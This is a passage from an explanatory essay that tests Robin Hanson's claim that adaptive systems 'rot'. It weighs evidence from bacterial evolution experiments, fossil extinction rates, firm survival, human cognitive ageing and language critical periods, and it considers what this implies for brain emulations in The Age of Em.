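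*The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) distinguishes two ways a specialist can lose its other abilities. In a trade-off, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that does harm in other environments spreads because it helps in the current one. In disuse, random mutations damage genes that the population no longer needs. These mutations do no harm for now, so natural selection does not remove them and they build up.

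The online shop could lose the ability to take postal orders in either way. Its programmers might delete that code to make the checkout faster, which would be a trade-off. Or they might leave the code in place but stop using it, so that nobody notices when an edit elsewhere breaks it. Only the trade-off results from successful adaptation, which Hanson blames for rot. Disuse would erode a population's abilities even if it had stopped adapting.

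It is hard to tell from the lost abilities alone whether adaptation interfered with them or they decayed through disuse. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* explains that adaptation to one food is more likely to interfere with the use of foods that the cell breaks down by a different chemical pathway. But those pathways are also the most likely to fall into disuse.

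Timing and mutation rates better distinguish trade-offs from disuse. Losses from trade-offs should appear early, while a population is adapting fastest, and similar populations should often lose the same abilities. Losses from disuse should take longer and depend on the mutation rate. The ancestor of Lenski's bacteria had about one mutation per genome every thousand generations. Mutations with no effect on fitness become established at the rate they arise, so a population would accumulate about 20 of them in 20,000 generations. But some of the populations became "mutators", with defective DNA repair and a mutation rate around 100 times higher, so disuse should harm them far sooner.

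In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski tested how the populations' ability to use 95 foods had changed over the first 20,000 generations. They measured respiration, the chemical activity of cells breaking down food. Many populations had lost the ability to use the same foods, mostly early on. The mutators had lost slightly more abilities than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were the main cause of the losses.

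Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found a serious problem with it. The test indicated that the bacteria had become worse at using glucose, although their competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% in the first 20,000 generations. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired but did not grow.

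When Leiby and Marx measured growth instead, the evolved bacteria did better than their ancestors in 165 cases and worse in 99 after 20,000 generations. After 50,000 generations, they did better in 119 cases and worse in 167. Populations with a normal mutation rate still had more gains (80) than losses (52), leaving 39 gains and 115 losses among the mutators. The share of gains might have been higher on a random set of foods, since the researchers had mostly picked foods for which the earlier test had indicated losses.

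Leiby and Marx also grew the bacteria at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C, because random mutations often make proteins less stable and a lower temperature can compensate. Mutators recovered in 35 of the 61 cases where they had stopped growing on a food, while non-mutators recovered in 6 of 23. This fits the view that disuse had gradually damaged the mutators' proteins.

Trade-offs may still explain some of the losses. Every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and Cooper attributes most of the early losses to trade-offs. All the populations also became worse at growing above 40°C and below 20°C during the first 20,000 generations. To be certain what caused any one loss, researchers would have to put single mutations into an ancestor and measure their effects. But the growth tests are strong evidence against the idea that getting better at one task usually makes an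 organism worse at most others.

Even a clear trade-off would differ somewhat from what Hanson means by rot. A growth test measures how well bacteria can immediately use a food they haven't encountered for decades, so a decline resembles forgetting in a neural network more than loss of plasticity. The populations could still acquire new abilities. After more than 30,000 generations, one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in its flask from the start. By 50,000 generations, strains from four populations could also grow within two days on succinate and related compounds, which the ancestor could not do.

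### Bacteria that had to keep changing

Lenski's bacteria had the same food throughout, but Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, made *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch back and forth between two forms for about three years. One form makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface, and the other makes none and lives among the mat-builders. At each stage, a lineage had to produce the other form by mutation within a fixed time. The researchers then used a single colony of that form to start the next stage.

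The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. If a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. This selected for lineages that were good at changing, because those that could not change left no descendants.

One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, mutator lineages took over, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher than before. The last group made 80 switches and found a more precise solution. At first its lineages switched by mutating many different genes. These mutations solved the immediate problem equally well, but many of them left a lineage unable to make later switches, which is close to active rot.

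Over time, most of the changes involved a single gene that helps control cellulose production. The cell's copying machinery sometimes mistakenly duplicated a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of this gene. An extra copy shifted how the rest of the gene was read and switched it off, and losing the extra copy switched it on again. Cells with the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells with other mutations. As the number of copies grew, mistakes became more common. Eventually this part of the gene mutated over 10,000 times as often as it had in the ancestor, while the rest of the genome mutated no faster than before.

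As lineages began to use the repeated sequence, the share that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. If the risks at each switch were independent, a lineage with a 26% risk would have about one chance in 30 billion of surviving 80 switches, and one with a 10% risk would have about one in 4,600. Even the improved lineages therefore depended on successful lineages replacing failed ones. Barnett and colleagues found that all four groups would have died out early without this replacement.

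This supports Hanson's guess that evolution prevents rot through large sacrifices. It also shows that these sacrifices mainly prepare a lineage for one familiar change. Parter and colleagues' simulated circuits had the same limitation, although lineages with the repeated sequence could also adjust to a different rate of switching and were more likely to pick up other helpful mutations. The mutators had a more general way to change quickly, but Lenski's populations suggest that a high mutation rate eventually destroys abilities a lineage isn't using.

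An organism, or a part of one, can also become more adaptable without having to switch. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers evolved a protein under strong selection for yellow fluorescence and then began selecting for a new colour. The strongly selected proteins folded more reliably, so they could tolerate more mutations, and they evolved the new colour faster.

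### Extinction and age

Fossils can't show how fast an extinct species would have adapted, but they can show whether old species die out more readily than young ones. If species rot, the risk should rise with age. The usual baseline is a constant hazard, which means that the chance of dying out in the next million years is the same however long the species has already lasted. With a constant hazard *h*, the share of species still alive after time *t* is

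e^(−ht).

For example, if half the species in a group die out every 4 million years, a species that has already lasted 20 million years has the same 50% chance of lasting another 4 million as a new species.

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that extinction follows this pattern, which became known as the law of constant extinction. He explained it with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A species keeps adapting, but its competitors do too, so its risk of extinction doesn't fall. On this view, species don't become more vulnerable as they age, and experience gives them no lasting advantage.

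Better data have since cast doubt on the law, but mostly because extinction risk seems to fall with a species' age, whereas rot would make it rise. University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the ‘aging process’ in species* (2024) describes repeated findings that young species are especially likely to die out. James Saulsbury and his colleagues explained these findings with the neutral theory of biodiversity, in which similar species compete for limited resources and luck decides which do well. A new species starts with a small population, so it either dies out soon or grows and becomes safer. The model closely matched the survival of fossil zooplankton.

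A good match doesn't show that the model is right. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, doubts that young species are generally at higher risk, and points out that the Red Queen hypothesis could accommodate the pattern anyway. For instance, young species may be at higher risk because they live in only a small area. Some apparent extinctions may also be species that changed so much that palaeontologists gave the later form a new name. Counting these successful adaptations as deaths would be particularly misleading in a study of rot.

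Neutral theory also implies that common species should last longer than rare ones. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* tested this on radiolarians, another kind of plankton, in the Southern Ocean and the eastern Pacific. It found no relation in either region between how common a species was and how long it lasted.

Old lineages might also look safer because the fragile ones have already died out. Suppose 1,000 genera (groups of related species) arise together. Half are tough, with a 10% chance of dying out in each period, and half are fragile, with a 50% chance. In the first period, 30% of the genera die out. In the sixth, when very few fragile ones are left, 12% of the remaining genera die out, although none has become tougher.

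This could even hide rot. Suppose the risk to every genus instead grows by a twentieth each period. By the sixth period, each surviving genus is 28% more likely to die out than it was at the start, but the overall extinction rate has fallen from 30% to about 14%. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the genera had improved with age.

Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tried to separate these effects in a large collection of marine fossils. In their model, each genus has a fixed toughness from the start and a different amount of luck at each extinction event. The model removes as many genera as actually died out, starting with those that have the lowest combined toughness and luck. With one adjustable number, the importance of luck, it predicted the survival rates of genera of different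 ages to within about 6 percentage points. At the best setting, bad luck caused more than half of the extinctions.

Tikhonov and colleagues then let toughness rise or fall steadily with age. This hardly improved the model's fit, and the best rate of change was almost zero. Of the fossil results, this is the most useful for assessing Hanson's claim, because the analysis tests for rot after allowing for the loss of fragile genera. It doesn't rule out rot in particular lineages, since some could have weakened while others grew stronger, and earlier research on some groups of plankton found that extinction risk rose with age. A genus can also survive while new species within it replace old ones, much as Linux survives while its maintainers replace old drivers.

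Whether specialists die out sooner is a separate question. Jonathan Payne and Seth Finnegan found in 2007 that, for most of the past 500 million years, marine genera with wide geographic ranges were more likely to survive. Many generalists have wide ranges, but a wide range protects a genus even if it never adapts, because a local disaster can't reach all its members. Specialists may also die out because the nearest way of life that would save them requires too many changes at once. One of Hanson's readers made this point, and doubted that studying which species leave descendants could distinguish it from rot or luck. In the NK model, too, a system may be stuck on its peak without having lost any ability to change.

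### Old firms

Hanson thinks firms rot much as software does. In Minds Almost Meeting, he says that small firms need few rules and growing firms invent their own procedures instead of adopting a standard set. Each department comes to make assumptions about the others. If the designers want to change a product, the factory and the marketing department may object, because they would have to change too. The firm becomes stable but hard to adapt, and younger competitors overtake it. He notes on Overcoming Bias that few firms last for centuries.

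He also cites the faster growth of young firms. This is weak evidence, because growth rates fall for simpler reasons. A chain with 10 shops that opens 5 more in a year grows by 50%, while a chain with 100 shops that opens 5 more grows by 5%. The larger chain may be just as good at opening shops, or it may already have one in every town with enough customers to support it.

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations resist change because customers and investors favour those that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to do things in much the same way each time, which makes its structure hard to change. Hannan and Freeman called this structural inertia and expected it to increase with age. They also expected older organisations to be less likely to die, unless they tried to change their core structure, which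 would expose them to some of the same risks as a new organisation.

Their theory implies that a firm can become less adaptable and safer at the same time. Hanson would expect it to become less adaptable but not safer. A manager may be sensible to refuse to reorganise such a firm, since customers pay for its reliability and a reorganisation could put that at risk.

In 2015, Madeleine Daepp and her colleagues studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's risk of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on how long it had been listed. About half the companies were gone after ten years, whatever their industry, which corresponds to a risk of about 6.7% a year.

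If firms generally rotted, and rot was a major cause of death, the risk of death should have risen with age. But a constant rate could also result from two opposite trends, as in the example of the genera, if weak firms disappeared early while the survivors slowly became more rigid. Listed companies have also often survived their most dangerous years before they join the market, so these figures are a poor guide to small new businesses.

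Many of the companies in the study merged with another company or were bought by one, rather than failing. A software firm might sell itself because its product is obsolete and its programmers can't modify it, or it might attract a buyer because its product is easy to adapt. Either way, it disappears from the stock market and counts as a company death, even though in the second case the product and the people who maintain it may carry on almost unchanged under a new owner.

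In a 2000 study of semiconductor and biotechnology patents, Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart found that older firms produced new inventions at a higher rate, but that those inventions lagged further behind the latest technology. This is better evidence for Hanson than the death rates are, because the firms were still inventing but had trouble keeping up with changes outside. The lag could also reflect a reasonable decision to build on what they already knew, like the Java programmer's decision to ignore newer languages.

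Survival also depends on how much competition an organisation faces. Hanson told Callard that armies often deteriorate during a long peace, and that nobody notices until the next war. Government agencies may likewise decay for decades without closing, because critics can't point to anything concrete enough to unite people against them. Callard raised the example of universities. Some are among the oldest institutions in the world, but she thinks universities have become much more bureaucratic since about 1970. They may have survived because they adapt well, or only because few rivals could replace them.

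## Human ageing: learning or bodily damage

Hanson counts the human mind as a case of software rot. People find some new things harder to learn as they get older, and he thinks their earlier learning is probably the cause. Lemire points to physical damage to the brain and weaker incentives to learn. Some kinds of learning may also end on a developmental schedule, long before any physical decline. The cause matters for brain emulations, which would keep learning without a body that wears out.

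### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists divide mental ability into two broad kinds, fluid and crystallised intelligence. NeoAcademic's *Is Age-Related Mental Decline Not As Bad As We Think?* (2014) defines fluid intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems or remember large amounts of unfamiliar information. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary. Hanson told Callard that a brain starts with the fluid kind and ends up with the crystallised kind, and he treats this change as rot.

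The two do follow different courses. In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine combined the online test results of 48,537 people with published norms for standard intelligence and memory tests. Some abilities peaked around the end of secondary school, others levelled off in early adulthood and began to decline in people's thirties, and a few did not peak until the forties or later. Vocabulary was among the last to peak.

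These figures come from comparing people of different ages at one time, which can exaggerate decline because older generations had less schooling. Studies that test the same people repeatedly avoid this problem, but practice at the tests can hide some of the decline.

If new knowledge made a mind rigid, people whose knowledge grew fastest should lose fluid ability fastest. Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues reported the opposite in 2022, using data from two large studies that had followed adults over time. People with larger losses in fluid ability tended to gain less knowledge, or even to lose some. This counts against Hanson's view but doesn't refute it, because poor health could damage both fluid ability and knowledge, hiding a smaller harmful effect of learning.

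### Knowledge that slows the learner

The linguist Michael Ramscar and four colleagues make the best-known case for learning as the cause in *The myth of cognitive decline* (2014). They argue that older people do worse on many tests because they have more knowledge to search. Their evidence is computer simulations in which the patterns seen in ageing adults appear as the model acquires knowledge. As Freethought Blogs' *Countering the idea of inevitable age-related cognitive decline* (2014) explains, a simulation can isolate the effect of learning because the computer's processing power doesn't decline. The simulations also correctly predicted that older adults would differ more from one another and respond more to fine distinctions between test items.

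The simulations show that learning could produce these patterns without any damage, but a model with no ageing body can't show how much damage contributes in people. They therefore don't support Ramscar's stronger conclusion, reported in Medical Xpress' *Forget about forgetting* (2014), that older people's brains do not get weak and that "they simply know more".

Lemire had a different objection to the idea that an ever-growing memory slows people down. He argued that people can recall something without searching everything they know, just as Google can search a growing web without slowing to a crawl. A computer can find a word in a sorted list of a thousand in about 10 steps, and in a list of a million in about 20. Lemire learned to play the flute nearly forty years ago and doubts that those memories slow down anything else he does. However, human memory may not work like a sorted list,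 and similar memories can interfere with each other.

In *The mismeasurement of mind*, Ramscar, Sun and colleagues propose a more specific way that knowledge could interfere. They examine a memory test in which people hear pairs of words, such as "jury" and "eagle", and later must recall "eagle" when they hear "jury". In one set of results from 400 adults, average scores fell from 78% among people in their twenties to 70% among those in their thirties, and no later decade brought a larger drop. Bodily damage seems unlikely to explain such a large drop so early in life.

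Their simulation uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals and people learn associations:

change in link = learning rate × (outcome − total prediction).

The outcome is 1 if "eagle" follows and 0 if it doesn't, and the total prediction is the sum of the links from everything present. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, "jury" has no link to "eagle", and something else present already predicts "eagle" with a strength of 0.3. If "eagle" doesn't follow, the link from "jury" falls to −0.03, which means the learner has begun to learn that the words don't go together.

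This makes the pair harder to learn later. If "jury" is the only cue, a learner whose link starts at 0 needs 7 presentations to bring it above 0.5, while one whose link starts at −0.3 needs 10, even though both learn at the same rate. Everyone gets the same number of presentations in the memory test, so the more experienced learner scores lower.

Ramscar and colleagues trained their model on six word pairs, including "jury–summons" 80 times and "jury–eagle" only 10 times. As the model received more training on the sensible pairs, its link from "jury" to "eagle" weakened and eventually became negative. The coin-tossing program slowed down in a similar way.

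They then tested people of similar ages with different amounts of experience. They gave a German version of the memory test to 20 younger and 20 older native speakers, and to the same numbers of Chinese people who had learned German as a second language. The older Chinese participants knew far less German than the older native speakers, with an average vocabulary score of 40 compared with 84, but did better on the memory test. Among the older participants, those with doctorates did worse than those without, which the researchers attribute to their having read more.

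The groups were small, and the "older" people were only 38 to 53, so the result is weak evidence about old age. People who move abroad and learn German may also have unusually good memories. The Chinese speakers' advantage disappeared and then reversed on the hardest pairs, where the theory predicts that inexperience should help most. Ramscar and colleagues suggest that the older Chinese speakers turned to Chinese for help with those pairs, but they had no direct evidence of this.

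Even if the explanation is right, it covers only part of what Hanson means by rot. A native speaker who struggles with "jury–eagle" has learned something true about German or English. Older adults also remember realistic grocery prices better than unrealistic ones, so their knowledge helps when new material matches it.

*Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* describes research by Dubossarsky and colleagues that mapped which words people associate with one another. The networks were sparse in childhood and adolescence, dense in mid-life, and sparse again in old age, with more isolated words. Cognitive decline, lifelong learning, or both could explain this. These are links between words, not brain cells, but Hanson's account would be easier to believe if the networks had kept getting denser.

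### Expectations and habits

Knowledge can also stop people from considering an unusual answer. In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Alison Gopnik and colleagues compared four- and five-year-olds with university students, using a machine that lit up when certain objects, called "blickets", were on it. Some participants first saw examples in which the machine lit up only when two blickets were on it. They then saw a new set of objects whose behaviour fitted either that rule or the more usual one, in which a single blicket is enough.

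The children were more likely than the adults to apply the two-blicket rule. Suppose an adult starts with odds of 10 to 1 against that rule and a child with odds of 2 to 1 against it. If the examples are five times as likely under the two-blicket rule as under the alternative, the adult still has odds of 2 to 1 against it, while the child now has odds of 5 to 2 in its favour. The adult's stronger initial doubt may be reasonable, since one switch is enough to turn on most machines.

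The experiment shows a difference in flexibility but doesn't isolate its cause. Children have less experience than adults, but their brains are also less mature, and they may be more willing to try unlikely guesses. A few more examples might also have persuaded the adults, in which case they had not lost the ability to learn the rule.

Experiments on chess players separate the effects of knowledge from those of age more clearly. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave expert players a position with a familiar five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one. Many found the familiar checkmate and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at squares involved in the first solution. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, the experts could find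 the shorter one.

The players' bodies were the same age in both versions of the problem, so the familiar solution must have caused the difference. It reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations lower in skill, but their ability returned as soon as the familiar solution was removed. The strongest players were the least affected, whereas they should have had the most trouble if experience generally made minds rigid.

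### When grammar becomes harder to learn

People who start learning a language as adults seldom become as good as native speakers, and researchers call the years of easier learning a critical period. But the latest age at which someone can start and still reach a native level is not the age at which the ability to learn declines. Suppose it takes ten years to master a language and the ability to learn drops sharply at 15. Anyone who starts after the age of 5 will not have enough time to master the language before the drop, even though a 14-year-old still learns as fast as ever.

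In 2018 Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, separated these by using an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect. People shared the quiz more than 300,000 times on Facebook, and the researchers analysed results from 669,498 of those who took it. The participants had begun learning English at many different ages and had anywhere from a few years to several decades of practice. While the learning rate r is constant, the model for their knowledge of grammar is

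knowledge = 1 − e^(−E × r × years),

where E allows for how much English a person hears. If E × r is 0.15, a learner knows about 78% of the grammar after 10 years and 95% after 20. If the rate halves, it takes 20 years to reach 78%.

The model fitted best when the learning rate stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. Learners had to start by about 10 to 12 to reach the level of people who had grown up with two languages. The decline began at 17.3 for grammar that children master early and at nearly the same age, 18.2, for grammar they master late.

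The researchers argue that this rules out gradually accumulating interference from the first language. A child who starts English at 12 already has twelve years of another language, but still learns at the full rate. If every year of the first language made English harder to learn, the decline would have begun in early childhood.

That is evidence against steady rot, but not against rot like the online shop's, where links cause little trouble for years and then a great deal. Hartshorne and colleagues say they can't rule out interference that builds up non-linearly. They also leave open a late change in the brain or a social change, since many people start work or leave home at about that age. Tenenbaum told MIT News that any of these life changes might affect how fast a person learns a language.

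One worry was that the sharp drop was an artefact of the model. *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects* (Chen and Hartshorne, 2021) used more data and a more flexible curve, and accounted for the difficulty of each question. Its four estimates of when the decline began ranged from 17.9 to 18.3 years of age.

In *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022), Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the original data and reached a different conclusion. When they modelled each type of learner separately, a curve with no sudden break fitted better for native speakers, people who had grown up with two languages, and those who had moved to an English-speaking country early. There was a break only for people who had learned English elsewhere (at 18.6 years) or had moved later (at 19.0). They attribute the break to schooling and social life. If so, the apparent loss of ability at 17 or 18 could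 largely be due to lessons ending.

Adults aren't worse than children at every part of learning a language. In the first few months they usually learn faster, perhaps because they use deliberate strategies and draw on their first language. They also remain good at learning words. *Input and Age‐Dependent Variation in Second Language Learning* mentions research in which late learners' brains showed a characteristic response to new words after only 14 hours of teaching.

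### Molecular brakes in animals

Animals have clearer critical periods. A white-crowned sparrow learns its song between about 10 and 50 days after hatching, and a bird that hears no adult song in that time sings abnormally (Mayberry and Kluender, 2017, *Rethinking the critical period for language*). Networks trained on blurred photographs also had critical periods, so a biological schedule isn't the only possible cause. But in animals, researchers can alter the biology without changing past experience.

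Most of these experiments concern vision. If a young rat has one eye closed for several days, much of its visual cortex, which processes sight, starts responding mainly to the open eye. An adult rat's cortex hardly changes. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected adult rats with an enzyme that breaks down part of the mesh of molecules around their brain cells. Closing one eye then changed the adults' cortex much as it would a young rat's. In 2010 Hirofumi Morishita and colleagues found that adult mice also kept this flexibility if they lacked Lynx1, a protein that dampens signals in the brain.

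These adult animals had as much visual experience as any others, so if experience had tangled their brains the way programmers tangle old code, dissolving some of the mesh should not have been enough to restore flexibility. Molecules that act as brakes seem to explain the loss of flexibility better, at least for this kind of learning.

However, experience helps put these brakes in place. The visual critical period lasts longer in animals raised in the dark, so age alone doesn't end it. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues used the same enzyme in a part of adult animals' brains that handles fear, and fear memories formed afterwards were easier to erase. An adult brain may therefore be hard to change partly because the brakes protect what it has learned.

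### Loss of brain tissue

Damage is easier to demonstrate than to link to a particular loss of ability. In 2012 Anna Hedman and colleagues pooled 56 studies that had scanned healthy people's brains more than once. After 35, the brain shrank by about 0.2% a year, rising to about 0.5% a year by 60. If the rate rises evenly, the total loss by 60 is about 8%.

In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen estimated that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has only about 10% fewer neurons at 90 than at 20. Much of the brain's shrinkage with age must therefore come from other changes, such as smaller cells and fewer connections. A commenter on Overcoming Bias called the death of brain cells with age "enormous", which is an exaggeration for healthy people.

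Ramscar and colleagues argue that such changes don't prove decline, because a brain might also shrink as it adapts to save energy. Researchers usually call the changes harmful because they accompany falling test scores, but Ramscar's team thinks the scores are misleading. Their argument works better for verbal tests than for laboratory rodents. Old rats and mice often have trouble learning mazes, even though most have spent their lives in plain cages with very little to learn.

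### Less reason to learn

An older person may also have less to gain from learning. Suppose a course costs £20,000, including lost wages, and raises earnings by £2,000 a year. If both retire at 65, a 25-year-old gains £60,000 overall, while a 60-year-old loses £10,000. The older worker would be right to refuse the course even if both could learn equally well.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias disagreed about how much lost ability contributes to older scientists' resistance to new theories. One thought a decline in fluid intelligence couldn't explain the resistance, because people lose only about 5 IQ points a decade. Another replied that a top scientist is only 10 or 15 points ahead of ordinary researchers, so that lead could be gone by age 50 or 60.

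The tendency of older scientists to resist new theories may be weak. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues examined how British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution in the decade after he published it. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance.

Strong motivation can sometimes overcome a late start. Mayberry and Kluender describe two women who first encountered Egyptian Arabic in their early twenties and married Egyptian men. One of them had taught herself the language. Eight of 13 teachers of Arabic judged the women's speech native-like. Researchers sought them out because such learners are rare, so their success doesn't show what most adults would achieve with the same motivation.

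### Separating age from experience

No human study has kept the body young while experience accumulated. Hartshorne and colleagues could separate age from years of English because people begin learning English at different ages. But everyone begins learning from life at birth, so a person's age equals their total years of experience, and no sample, however large, can separate the two. People of the same age differ in how much they have learned, but they often also differ in health, schooling and natural ability.

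Researchers can compare people of the same age who differ in one kind of experience, as Ramscar and colleagues did with German. A more striking comparison comes from a 2002 study by Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi of deaf adults who had not started learning American Sign Language until school age. Some had learned to speak before they lost their hearing, while others were born deaf and had little early access to any language. Those who had learned a language earlier became much better at signing. Early experience of language made later learning easier, and the lack of it did lasting harm. Mayberry and Kluender therefore argue that a first language supports the learning of a second.

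Animal researchers can instead change an animal's body without changing its experience. In 2014 Saul Villeda and colleagues repeatedly injected old mice with blood plasma from young ones, after which the old mice did better on tests of memory and spatial learning. The treatment erased nothing the mice had learned, so at least part of their earlier difficulty must have been physical. Other experiments vary the animals' experience. Mice kept with toys, tunnels and companions usually learn mazes better than mice from plain cages, even when they are old. But mice have far less to unlearn than a sixty-year-old engineer, so these experiments can't rule out a harmful effect from decades of specialised knowledge.

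## Brain emulations and other long-lived digital minds

Hanson thinks a brain emulation, or em, would grow mentally rigid as it gained experience, even without an ageing body. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he uses this expectation to predict how long workers in an em economy would stay useful and who would replace them.

### What an em would be spared

To make an em, engineers would scan one person's brain, record the features of its cells and the connections between them, and build a computer model that processes signals the same way. According to the book's opening chapters, *Introduction*, people could then talk to the em and give it a job. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers would need to understand how each type of cell handles signals, but not why the brain works at higher levels. They might therefore be able to copy a mind long before anyone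 could redesign one.

Ems were still a distant prospect in 2026. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to build a simple computer model, which correctly predicted neurons that make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons. The connections in Shiu's model were also fixed, so it couldn't learn or become rigid from learning.

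An em would have no living neurons to lose or arteries to clog, but a scan of a 60-year-old would record any damage the brain had already suffered. Learning, which Hanson blames for rigidity, could also keep making the em less flexible after the scan, and so could the brain's built-in schedule of changes with age. If people have molecular brakes like those that limit learning in adult mice, an accurate model of an adult brain would have to reproduce their effects, and might also reproduce the process that strengthens them with age.

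Engineers could try to separate these causes by saving a copy of an em at 30, putting a second copy through a century of varied work, and letting a third spend a century doing very little. They could then give all three the same new job to learn. If only the hard-working copy was slow to learn it, its past learning would be the likely cause. If the idle copy was just as slow, the cause might be the timetable, lack of practice or an error in the model, which could match a person closely for a week and still drift over a century.

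### A useful life of about a century

Hanson's argument has three premises, of which the third follows from how ems reproduce:

1. Minds become less flexible as experience adapts them to particular environments.
2. Engineers will understand brains too poorly to reorganise an em, beyond a limited set of tweaks.
3. Employers can cheaply copy a younger em to do the same work.

He concludes that an old em eventually can't compete and must either end or retire to a much slower speed, while a less experienced copy takes its place.

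Hanson gives several figures for how long this takes. *Introduction* mentions a "century-long subjective career", meaning a century as the em experiences it. It also says most ems would be near their most productive age, which is "somewhere between 50 and a few centuries". In his summary of the chapter on retirement, Hanson says ems would stop being competitive "within a subjective few centuries". He put a useful career at "perhaps a subjective century" in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), but on Overcoming Bias he recalled guessing "a few subjective centuries". The figures may differ partly because he expects the most productive age to depend on the job.

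None of these figures comes from data, because nobody has lived that long, and in the oldest people the effects of long experience are hard to separate from those of an ageing brain. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought people's brains improve for many decades as they learn one task after another, and decline only because their cells age. If so, an em might have no reason to retire.

The typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed, so a subjective century would take

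100 × 365.25 days / 1,000 ≈ 36.5 days,

or about five weeks. The book considers speeds of up to a million times human speed, at which a century would pass in 53 minutes. At a thousandth of human speed, it would take 100,000 years. Hanson's limit applies to how much an em has experienced, whatever the date.

The limit doesn't fit easily with Hanson's picture of em work. He expects the em economy to double about once a month, so it would grow a little more than twofold during a typical em's career. Today's economy doubles about every 15 years, so it grows about eightfold during a 45-year human career. *Introduction* therefore says that typical ems wouldn't need to retrain much. A worker whose job hardly changes has little need to readapt, and Hanson makes an exception to rot for stable environments.

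On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he said that a typical em would experience about a century of subjective time while the economy doubled once, and that after roughly that point its mind would be too fragile to compete. Em careers may therefore end partly because the work has changed. If so, a faster em could stay useful for more subjective time, because the work would change more slowly from its point of view.

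Competition could also end an em's career well before its mind had become very rigid. Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of running an em. Suppose running one costs $100 a day, a younger em earns $103, and rigidity has reduced an older em's earnings to $98. The older em can't cover its running costs, although it is still 95% as productive as the younger one. An employer today would probably keep a human worker who had declined this much, because a replacement takes decades to raise and years to train.

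Retirement would at least be cheap, because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed. An em that slowed from 1,000 times human speed to ordinary human speed could live for nearly three years on what it used to spend in a day.

### Returning to a younger copy

Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so a rigid em could go back to a younger state. *Introduction* suggests that the associates of a depressed or lovesick em might likewise restore a version from before the problem appeared, instead of trying to cure the em. The restored em would lack everything it had learned since, just as a language model lacks its later training when a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint. An em of 150 that returned to its state at 50 would lose a century of skills and friendships, and would know its older self only from records.

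How much this matters depends on how much of the lost experience the job requires. Suppose a firm saves an accountant em at age 50 and starts each day's work from that copy. Each day's version ends in the evening, so the saved copy never gets older. Every ten subjective years, the tax rules change, and the firm gives one version a month's training and saves the result as its new master copy. After 1,000 subjective years, the firm has done this 100 times, and the master copy has aged only 100 months, to about 58.

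Hanson's scenario already contains the parts of this arrangement. Firms train one em and then copy it many times. Ems also split off "spurs", copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire, and at any one time most ems are spurs. So even in his scenario, rot might limit ems much less than a century-long career suggests. Hanson acknowledges that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks. An accountant may lose little that way, but the designer of a large project might need decades of unbroken memory, and would age while acquiring it.

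A firm that restores a younger copy replaces the old mind rather than making it flexible again, but replacement is a minor burden if it takes a moment and loses only a day's memories.

He expects some replacements to come from new scans. In his scenario, the first scans destroy the brain and are of people at the peak of their careers, while later ones are of young people who are better able to learn. He guesses that the em era might last just a year or two, so a 20-year-old scanned during it would have grown up before it began. They would have a flexible mind but would need to learn almost everything about the em world.

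### Repairing an old mind

Peter McCluskey, reviewing *The Age of Em* on Bayesian Investor (2016), finds the second premise one of the book's most uncertain assumptions. He doubts that ems would remain too opaque to re-engineer dramatically for as long as Hanson expects. Hanson allows for moderate improvements, which at most double an em's IQ before further tweaks bring little. McCluskey finds Hanson's reasons for expecting these tweaks to have small effects somewhat plausible, but thinks they will convince few sceptics. He was concerned with intelligence, but engineers who could redesign ems might also be able to prevent rigidity. Sotala (2012), surveying the advantages of digital minds, also concluded that how easily minds can be modified would strongly affect how quickly they could exploit those advantages.

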